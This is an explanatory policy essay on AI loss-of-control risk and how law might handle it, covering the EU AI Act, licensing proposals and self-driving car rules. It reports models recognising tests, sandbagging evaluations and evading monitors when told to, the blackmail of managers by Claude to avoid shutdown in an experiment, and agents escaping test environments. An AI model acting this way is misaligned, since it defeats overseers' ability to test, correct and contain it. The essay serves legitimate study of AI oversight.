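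Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, since a good imitation of a person pursues its aims about as competently as the person would. In 2024, he regarded language models as a hybrid, strong because they imitate human text and only weakly shaped by reinforcement learning. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning to train models for reasoning and long tasks, so the exemption now covers less than it did. He also described a safer design in which the system works inside a sealed room and receives reward only for what happens before the door opens. It would have no incentive to influence anything outside, though he admitted it would be inconvenient for many businesses.

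There is now evidence for part of the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about their review, adds that some models can change their behaviour accordingly. This is a problem for anyone who certifies a model based on its test results, including an outside auditor.

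It does not show that the models are hiding anything. A model might recognise a test and behave more cautiously because its training rewarded caution in situations that looked like tests, with no long-term aim behind it. A model that was hiding something could produce the same clean result, so a tester may not be able to tell the two apart. The dilemma does not rule out tests of what a system can do, as opposed to what it would choose to do. For example, a system that cannot carry out a ten-step plan cannot escape in a way that requires one. But these tests also lose their value if a system can fail on purpose without anyone noticing.

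### What mathematics can and cannot rule out

Computability theory, the study of which problems a computer can solve at all, limits how far proofs about a program's behaviour could replace tests. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

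Suppose a perfect checker could examine any program and determine whether it will ever shut off the heating in an occupied house. An engineer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, leaves the heating on if the checker predicts a shutoff, and shuts it off if the checker doesn't. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to superintelligent systems and concluded that no general procedure could contain one by first calculating whether it would harm people.

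The theorem only rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every possible program. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones they wrote to be easy to analyse. A checker can also return "don't know", and a regulator could refuse every system that gets that result. The limit applies as much to accounting software, which companies already rely on, as it does to AI. Most importantly, people can often prevent an outcome without predicting the program that might cause it. For example, a mechanical frost guard can keep a radiator above 8 degrees whatever the software does.

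The practical obstacles to prediction are much more troublesome than the theoretical one. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the enormous number of values inside a language model, and even the people who ran the training mostly don't know what those values mean. Bengio and colleagues say that developers often cannot meaningfully explain a model's behaviour, anticipate particular failures or show that such failures will not occur. They also describe an "evaluation gap": performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards. For instance, leading models can pass medical exams, but in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

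Gardhouse and colleagues open with an example of this in an AI agent, Anthropic's attempt to have its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees asked for and adjusted the stock to their tastes. But it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and offered to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Months later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

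Anthropic learned little from the machine's success in one office about how it would do in the next, where different people were trying to get things out of it. This is also a problem for product law, which tends to assume that a maker can learn about a product's risks by testing it before sale. The sums were trivial, though, and nothing in the story suggests that the machine was resisting control.

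### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the text reflects what the model is doing, a monitor can spot a bad plan before the model carries it out. Such monitoring seems to address Cohen's dilemma, because a system that was only pretending to behave might reveal the pretense in its chain of thought. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

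OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to, it could underperform on evaluations undetected and sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of control over its own reasoning text, up from 16.1% for Sol, and describes this as an improvement. For oversight, however, text that a model can shape on request is weaker evidence of what the model is doing.

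These findings come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show ability rather than inclination. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides secret messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. It also reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol, and that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. However, if the flags relied on reading the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check models beyond reading their chain of thought.

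Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were more worried about future models. Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes the model's internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly so it can do more of its work without writing it down. The experts feared that competitors would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. Without one, a company that accepted weaker performance to make its models easier to monitor would be at a disadvantage against companies that did not.

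### The case for ordinary controls

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of the view of AI behind Cohen's ban. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades, because organisations had to learn how to use them. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and adoption. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, so they expect people to have time to find and fix problems.

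They also object to treating control as a contest of intelligence between people and a machine. Safety depends on how much power people give a system, and engineers have plenty of experience limiting the power of things they do not fully trust. They can give a program only the access it needs for its task, build in fail-safes and circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong, and monitor it while it runs. None of this requires solving Russell's problem of stating human preferences correctly.

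Narayanan and Kapoor think the paperclip story leaves out the years before the catastrophe. A system that took instructions absurdly literally would already have failed at lesser jobs, so a company would not hand it important decisions. They prefer policies that make society more resilient and are wary of restricting who may build powerful systems, because that concentrates the technology in a few companies whose failures would affect everyone.

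The early results of the vending-machine experiments fit this account fairly well. Anthropic gave its model a small job, learned at little expense that the model was bad at it, and improved its performance with better tools and supervision. But the system then failed in the next office. If success in a limited trial does not carry over to new conditions, a company may give an AI agent more important work on weaker evidence than it realises. The evidence is weaker still if the model can recognise tests, because it may recognise a trial period as one and behave differently afterwards.

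Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for a loss of control that would be extremely costly or impossible to reverse. AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use their capabilities to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. They found that experts disagreed about the likelihood of such a loss, largely because they disagreed about future capabilities, how systems will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. Bengio, who co-wrote the case for a ban, chaired the review. Kapoor was one of its writers, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers.

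Cohen's argument is mostly about capability and propensity, and test recognition and declining monitorability support it to the extent that they make propensity harder to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor focus mostly on deployment. Limiting a system's access can work without anyone knowing what the system would choose to do, so evidence that models can mislead testers does not refute their argument. Evidence about whether such limits hold is more relevant. In the break-ins of 2026, AI agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, which is a reason not to assume that the limits hold. An engineer can fairly reply that stricter isolation would have stopped them. That reply is more convincing for a thermostat with a mechanical frost guard than for an AI agent that writes and runs code on a company's network, because the agent needs much of the access that a cautious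 engineer would want to withhold.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, still lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a research priority. There is not yet an agreed measurement of this risk that a legislature could use to settle the matter.

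## Europe writes its AI law as product-safety law, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the law that became the AI Act in April 2021, when nobody could measure that risk either. It took the method the EU already used for toys, lifts and medical devices and applied it to software, without trying to work out how much control people need over machines. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties fall on the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market.

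### How a toy gets its CE mark

Under EU product law, legislators write short "essential requirements", such as that a toy for a two-year-old must not present a choking hazard. European standards bodies turn each requirement into something an engineer can test. Under the toy standard, a toy fails if a loose part fits inside a small cylinder. A maker can ignore the standard and show that a toy is safe in another way, but the law presumes that a toy that passes the standard's tests meets the requirements they cover.

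Before selling the toy, the maker carries out a conformity assessment. Makers of many products can do this alone, while riskier products need an independent testing body. The maker then signs a declaration and puts the letters CE on the toy. The mark is the maker's own statement that the product complies, not an official approval. National inspectors, called market surveillance authorities, check products on sale and can order a recall.

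The AI Act adopts nearly all of this for "high-risk" AI systems. It also bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and requires that people be told when they are dealing with certain AI systems. It imposes few requirements on most other systems.

### One system from design to sale

Suppose a software company wants to start selling a program in January 2028 that ranks job applicants.

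Classification starts from the program's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The company says that the program helps employers decide whom to interview. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which a system can be high-risk, and evaluating job candidates falls under employment. (The other way for a system to be high-risk is as a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift.) The Act exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and ranking applicants involves profiling.

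The company now has to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the program is in use. The obvious risk is discrimination. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after discovering that it had learned from past hiring to mark down CVs that mentioned women's activities. So the company must examine its training data for bias. It must also make the program keep logs, write instructions for employers, declare how accurate the program is, and design it so that people can oversee it.

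For hiring software, the company does the conformity assessment itself. Its staff compare the technical documents and quality controls with the Act's requirements, and if they are satisfied, the company signs the declaration and adds a digital CE mark. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the technical standard covers ways of measuring accuracy and sets no pass mark. If the program agrees with experienced recruiters on 85% of candidates, the company decides whether that is enough, so it has much more room for judgment than a toy maker using the cylinder.

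The company then registers the program in an EU database and can begin selling it. An employer who buys it becomes a deployer and must follow the instructions, keep the logs, monitor the program and assign competent people to oversee it. After the sale, the company must keep collecting information about how the program performs and report serious incidents. The market surveillance authority can demand the documents and data, sometimes including the source code, and can have the program withdrawn. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority and ask the employer to explain what part the program played. The Act gives her no right to sue, so she would have to rely on discrimination law or another statute.

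### Models without an intended purpose

A large language model has no single intended purpose in this sense, because the same model can write a wedding speech, repair computer code and rank job applicants. Under the Commission's original method, a company using the model to rank applicants would have had to vouch for another company's model, which it could neither inspect properly nor retrain. Late in the negotiations, legislators therefore added separate rules for general-purpose AI models.

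All providers of general-purpose AI models must document them and give information to the companies that build on them. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which broadly means that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats models with systemic risk as the Act's equivalent of frontier models.

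A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion values and 10 trillion tokens of text would need

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations,

which is below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, and the stricter duties would apply. Nothing about the model suddenly changes at that point. The advantage of the threshold is that a provider can calculate the number before training ends, and must notify the Commission's AI Office when it expects to cross the line. The disadvantage, for AI agents, is that the number stays the same when somebody connects the model to a bank account.

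The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on its help site for companies, states that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This power would deal with the problem if the Commission used it in time.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail about the stricter duties, so a voluntary Code of Practice supplies it. More than a thousand people and organisations took part in writing the Code over nine months, under independent chairs, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A provider can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act or find its own way to comply. When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 providers had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Meta had refused.

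Providers that sign must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For loss of control, they have to consider whether a model can evade human oversight and how much autonomy it will have. They must test it with the kinds of tools and supporting software an AI agent would use, not just by asking it questions. Then they decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for what they don't know. If it isn't, they must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and assess it again. These duties apply from development, whereas most product rules apply from when a product goes on sale.

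The Code is more specific about finding this risk than about reducing it. Gardhouse and colleagues found that it sets out no particular oversight procedure or emergency stop for AI agents, and only briefly mentions making a model's reasoning visible. Providers choose the safeguards they consider appropriate and justify the choice. This flexibility is hard to avoid when researchers disagree about what works, but a provider can follow the Code's procedures and still have no reliable way to control the model. Even a thorough assessment may reach the wrong conclusion if models can recognise when they are being tested.

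Another part of the Code regulates the company more than the model. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment that requires a provider to decide who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that it is adequate. These people must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Toy law has no real equivalent to these requirements. Much of the Code is closer to the rules for running a bank than to product-safety law, although legislators kept the vocabulary of product safety for general-purpose models.

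In November 2026, an open letter to EU leaders, supported by Stuart Russell among others, objected that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. The letter asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Whether an AI agent is high-risk

The Commission's official position is that the Act already covers AI agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems therefore both apply, without a separate category for agents. The word "typically" leaves some doubt. MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that an earlier statement of the Commission's view prompted questions about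 whether agents always count as AI systems. For the products that companies sell, the more important question is whether they are high-risk.

The AI agent that froze the customer's house probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III includes the supply of heating, but only for safety components, and legislators narrowed that term in July 2026. An explanatory passage in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, limits it to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes systems that serve only purposes such as automation, convenience or "performance optimisation". Software sold to cut energy costs sounds like performance optimisation, even though it can switch off the heat in an occupied home. If the seller also promised protection against frost, the software might become high-risk, and the seller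 could have more legal duties than one who made no such promise.

The answer might be different if the heating company had bought a general-purpose AI agent to control the thermostats. Draft Commission guidelines of May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues welcome, would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. A company that advertises an AI agent for "any office task" would struggle to argue that nobody will use it to screen job applicants. The guidelines would close much of the gap for broad AI agents, but probably not for the narrow thermostat software.

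It is also unclear whether an AI agent that trains a company's own employees counts as education, or whether one that analyses leases becomes part of the justice system when the lease ends up in court. In a March 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Gardhouse and colleagues cite this as evidence that self-classification is difficult. But the experts were working with a draft of the Act, more than a year before its adoption, and the 106 cases were uses of AI in general. The study shows that the categories were hard to apply, but not how many AI agents would be hard to classify today.

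### Accuracy, oversight and the stop button

If an AI agent is high-risk, its provider must show that it is accurate, consistent and robust. These measures work well for software that recognises tumours in labelled images. They work less well when there is no single correct answer, as when an AI agent allocates scarce housing assistance. They also work less well when an agent pursues the right goal by the wrong means, because measuring how accurately it understands the goal would not reveal the problem. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude worked in a simulated company with the goal of promoting US industrial competitiveness. When it learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan.

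The Act's separate duty to manage risks is more useful here, because a provider that knows about the experiment can hardly call blackmail unforeseeable. But this duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of collusion between pricing programs at German petrol stations, which raised margins at customers' expense. The harm came from how the programs interacted, so a provider that tested one program alone could have missed it.

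Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to notice unexpected behaviour, interpret the system's output, override or reverse it, and use a stop button or something similar to halt the system "in a safe state". This is manageable for the hiring program, because it produces a list that the employer can throw away.

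An AI agent may have acted before anyone sees its output. If the thermostat software stops during a frost while the radiators are off, the house freezes, so a safe shutdown has to turn the heating back on. An AI agent that has sent 300 emails and paid two invoices may have no safe state to return to. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an automatic shutdown needs a trigger specified in advance, which is difficult when the agent works in situations nobody planned for. Providers can ease the problem by delaying irreversible steps, for instance by holding every payment for an hour. This would slow the agent down, but it would be a reasonable way to comply with Article 14.

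Oversight also depends on the deployer, of whom the Act demands less. Deployers must follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and suspend it when serious risks appear. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that providers must design and describe oversight measures but deployers do not have to put them into practice, which may go slightly too far. Article 26 also refers to deployers organising their resources to implement the measures the provider indicates, and a deployer who ignored a clear instruction to have an engineer approve every shutoff would breach the duty to follow instructions. But an inspector could enforce little if the provider wrote only "ensure appropriate human supervision".

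### Information that stays with the wrong company

The company that trains a model may know that the model tends to exploit loopholes. The company that turns it into an AI agent knows which tools the agent can use, and the heating company knows which houses are occupied. Preventing the accident may require all three pieces of information.

The Act requires model providers to give downstream companies a "good understanding" of a model's capabilities and limitations. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that, in practice, a provider can describe strong general performance, add a few broad caveats, and leave the buyer little means of demanding more. The company that builds the AI agent then has to explain to deployers weaknesses that it does not know well itself.

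The 2026 amendments help with one version of this problem. If a buyer changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the buyer takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documents, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for a high-risk use. A heating company that ignored such a restriction would have all of a provider's responsibilities but no right to the information it needed to meet them.

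The same gaps make it harder to find the cause of an accident. Providers must report a serious incident once they can establish a causal link to their system or model, but the evidence may be spread across several companies' records.

### The case for the method

Manufacturers, testing bodies and inspectors across Europe already know how product-safety law works. The law also puts the main duties on the company that can correct a fault in every copy. If the thermostat software has a dangerous default, one update from the developer could protect thousands of homes, whereas each heating company could protect only its own customers. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that some risks are best handled in the underlying model.

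The method also lets an inspector establish that hiring software marks down women, and order its withdrawal, without deciding whether the software has intentions or what kind of entity it is. Ning and Ding, by contrast, think that regulators must determine what kind of entity an autonomous system is before deciding which rules should govern it. The Act's definition of an AI system already allows for "varying levels of autonomy", so a system does not fall outside the law by becoming more autonomous.

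Legislators could still make duties depend more directly on autonomy. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) sorts AI agents into five levels and shifts responsibility from users to developers as users lose control. It mainly addresses liability, but a similar scale could bring the thermostat software under stricter safety rules. The scale would also need to account for possible harm, because an AI agent that books squash courts without supervision is highly autonomous but poses little danger.

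Much of what Gardhouse and colleagues criticise could also be fixed without a new theory of AI. Standards could specify how to test an AI agent over a long task, and guidelines could require instructions that deployers can follow. The harder problem, seen in Anthropic's office shops, is that an agent's good results in one setting are little evidence of how it will perform in the next. Agents with a fixed task and few permissions mostly avoid this problem, but it remains for an agent that can install new tools and work on a different company's network every day.

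### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

Nobody has yet tested these arguments on the high-risk rules in operation, because the EU postponed those rules. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for the Annex III areas were due to apply. The EU said it changed the Act mainly because the technical standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the deadlines for products already on the market.

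| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules, and enforcement powers for the Commission and national authorities |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products that EU law already regulates |
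| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Machinery, which includes many robots, now follows a separate route. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, and these should apply by August 2028.

The standards for high-risk systems come from a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are mostly from industry. Gardhouse and colleagues reported in 2026 that the standards were due in the last quarter of that year and that existing standards did not adequately reflect the characteristics of AI agents. If the process fails, the Commission can write binding technical specifications itself.

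There is still little official guidance on AI agents. The European Commission calls its views "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical work on evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. On 16 November 2026, according to Uuk, members of the Advisory Forum, a body of outside advisers under the Act, were discussing whether to take up AI agents or AI companions in their future work.

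## Proposals to license models, developers or uses, 2023 to 2026

In the EU, AI companies mostly check their own compliance. Under a licensing law, a company would have to wait for an authority's permission. Politicians often mention registration alongside licensing, but it is weaker because the company only has to tell the authority what it is doing.

### Three proposals from 2023

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, given to a subcommittee in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2023) said the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing AI models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities", but did not say where the threshold should be. At the hearing he also proposed a new agency that could revoke licences.

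In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published a more detailed scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). In September, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the subcommittee, released a short framework for a law through Blumenthal's office.

| Proposal | What triggers the licence | What the applicant must show | Who decides | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
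| Altman | Developing or releasing a model above a capability threshold | Tests by the company and by outsiders, with published results | A new agency | The agency can withdraw the licence |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | Releasing a frontier model widely, and possibly developing one | For release, compliance with safety standards; for development, security against theft and risk assessments before training | A regulator, new or existing | Regular reports, and a licence that lasts only while the company complies |
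| Senator Blumenthal's office | Developing advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing data and reporting incidents | An independent oversight body | Incident reports, a public database and enforcement |

None of the three proposals defines how safe a model has to be. The senators wanted companies to maintain a testing programme but set no required results. Anderljung and colleagues left the question to future standards and admitted that nobody yet had a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities. They thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023. Their reason for licensing development as well as release was that thieves could steal a model before its release, and that companies use models internally before selling them.

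### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants

Advocates of licensing often point to industries where it already works. Before a company can sell a blood-pressure drug in the United States, it must show in trials that the drug lowers blood pressure and that the benefit justifies the risks. It chooses the measurement in advance and compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't. Regulators then approve the drug for that use, and the molecule stays the same afterwards. (Doctors can still prescribe it for something else, so approval controls use less tightly than people often assume.)

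Aircraft regulators approve a design, and the maker needs fresh approval for significant changes. They expect the maker to keep the probability of a failure that would destroy a large airliner to around one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can fly long enough to test that, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. Nuclear regulators make similar calculations about damage to a reactor's core. In the United States, they also license the company that runs the plant and the operators at the controls.

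All this depends on a defined use, a measurable result, and a stable design. The thermostat software in the heating example meets these conditions fairly well. It has one job, an inspector can measure the temperature in the houses, and the regulator could require approval for updates.

A frontier model has no defined use, and its safety is much harder to measure. Suppose an AI agent completes 3,000 test tasks without doing anything dangerous. By a common rule of thumb, the upper limit on its true failure rate, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of tests, or 1 in 1,000. If it did a million tasks a day, it could still do something dangerous 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to once a day would take three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model behaved the same way in both. This difficulty led Cohen and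 colleagues to propose a ban instead of a licence.

Engineers cannot use the aircraft method either, because a language model has no separate parts with known failure rates. Adding a second copy of the model as a check helps less than adding a second hydraulic system to an aircraft, because both copies may make the same mistake.

Licensing the model itself is not a very stable design, because a developer can change what a model can do by connecting new tools, without changing its weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that the same model reliably performs better on many tasks when it has more time to think. A licence could limit tools and thinking time, but then the regulator would have to check how people run the model as well as the model itself.

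Anderljung and colleagues mention two less familiar regimes that fit frontier models better. Testing an experimental aircraft in the United States requires a special certificate, and the flights are restricted. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, follow handling rules, keep out people who pose a security risk and accept inspections. Neither regime requires proof of safety for a defined use. A development licence could work the same way, with inspectors checking who has access to a model, how well the company guards it and how it responds to incidents. They could verify most of that even if nobody could predict the model's behaviour.

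### Self-driving cars in Britain

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 licenses one use of AI, and it deals with autonomy more directly than any of the 2023 proposals.

A carmaker that wants to sell a car that drives itself on motorways must first get ordinary technical approval for the car, then apply for authorisation. The government can grant authorisation only if the car can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, and the government specifies where and in what circumstances the car may do so. The Act also requires the government to write safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

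Each authorised car has a named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how it drives. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company, order it to correct the fault, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company can face prosecution if it hides safety information.

The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car gives proper warning. The safety operator in the Tempe accident would not have had this immunity, because her job was to watch the road. Under a separate law from 2018, the insurer compensates an injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

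So the car remains a product, and a company is responsible for how it drives. Parliament did not have to decide whether the car had intentions, or make it a legal person or anyone's agent. As of 2025, the government planned to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

Something similar could work for the thermostats. A regulator could authorise the software for occupied homes, set a minimum temperature, and hold one company responsible for every house that fell below it. This would be harder for an AI agent sold for "any office task". Traffic law already describes good driving in detail, which no code does for office work, and a regulator can compare a self-driving car's record with those of millions of human drivers.

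### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would base the rules on the developer instead of the model or its use. The law would cover a company that, for example, spends at least a certain amount on AI research each year or uses at least a certain amount of computing power in total. They argue for this partly by showing what went wrong with California's SB 1047.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued those that failed. Developers would not have needed anyone's approval, so the bill did not create a licence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that smaller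 models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting.

The same month, OpenAI released its o1 models, which improved mainly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below California's threshold. Caputo (2025) warned that rules based on the first, largest stage of training would become less effective as companies found other ways to improve their models.

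It is also hard to define what counts as training. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for its final training run, 1.5 × 10^25 to have another model write practice material, and 10^25 on work it discards after a crash. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, just over the threshold, but the final run alone is well under it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting discarded work, because developers could otherwise hide substantial parts of their work. Legislators could write that rule into law, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect new questions to keep arising as training methods change, and states to answer them differently.

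A company's annual spending is easier to define and does not go out of date every time researchers find a better training method. Rules for companies can also cover more than the model itself, such as how a developer protects its algorithms or guards against an employee who might sabotage its safety systems. US law already regulates banks and insurers this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be, so their approach is compatible with a licence, such as the charter that banks need.

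Spending is also only a proxy, so a small company that cheaply copied a leading model's abilities would escape the law, at least until legislators lowered the limit. The approach also does little for the customer in the cold house, since the heating company and its supplier would spend far too little for the law to cover them. The proposal is meant only for the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan think build frontier systems, and leaves narrower software to other rules.

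### Whether AI is too unusual for product rules

In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Leicht argues more broadly for regulating the inputs to AI, including companies, data and computing power, instead of its outputs. He fears that product rules would either lead to "a technological revolution, supervised by Ernst & Young" or fail politically and leave nothing in their place.

He argues first that product rules do not allow the trade-offs that AI requires. The knowledge that makes a model a good tutor also makes it useful to a criminal, and a developer cannot reduce the damages it owes a victim by pointing to the children its model has taught. This is true of compensation, but other parts of product law do weigh benefits. Drug regulators approve medicines with serious side effects, and the risk-utility test for design defects takes into account the cost of a safer design. Making a company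 pay for an injury also doesn't stop it from selling the product. The argument is strongest where the public gets most of the benefits and the developer earns little from them, because liability could then discourage the developer from offering a model worth having.

Leicht also thinks autonomy breaks the link between a tool and its user. An AI agent might serve many people at once, or act on instructions so vague that its conduct can't really be attributed to anyone. He says strict liability could then paralyse companies that cannot predict what their systems will do. But the British law for self-driving cars assigns responsibility without needing that link. The named company is responsible for a swerve even if it didn't foresee it. Companies might well refuse such a role for less predictable systems.

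He also argues that checking products before sale does not prevent harms that no single product causes. If smartphones and social media have harmed teenagers' mental health, for example, checking the first iPhone would not have prevented it. That seems right, but entity-based regulation has the same problem, because no single company caused the harm either.

Internal deployment is the most serious gap, because a developer may lose control of a model before putting it on the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in OpenAI's own tests. The EU's Code of Practice covers this stage, but mostly through rules for the company, which is close to what Leicht recommends.

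These arguments show that product rules are incomplete, particularly for frontier developers. They don't justify abandoning product rules for hiring software or thermostats, where an inspector can identify the harm and the provider can correct it. Leicht accepts that his approach would allow "some preventable near-future harms", including scams and job losses. People who suffer those harms may reasonably object to giving up rules that would have prevented them.

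### Objections to licensing

Altman's proposal attracted suspicion partly because a licence can protect the companies that already have one. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in tests and paperwork. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. A high threshold would exempt the start-up, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers. But a threshold may only postpone the cost until the start-up becomes a serious competitor.

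A regulator can also come to depend on the companies it regulates. US aviation authorities let Boeing staff do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and did not fully understand software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The usual remedies are waiting periods before officials can work for industry, advice from independent experts, and conflict-of-interest rules, which the Blumenthal-Hawley framework included.

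These remedies help only if the regulator has enough experts of its own. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. It points to FINRA, the industry-run body that regulates US brokers under government supervision. An article in Lawfare describes a similar body for AI, whose rules would bind every frontier developer, with appeals to the supervising agency and then to federal court. It argues that careful governance design can limit capture. Such a body would bring in expertise quickly. But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and a body with fewer than ten powerful members might find it much harder to discipline one of them.

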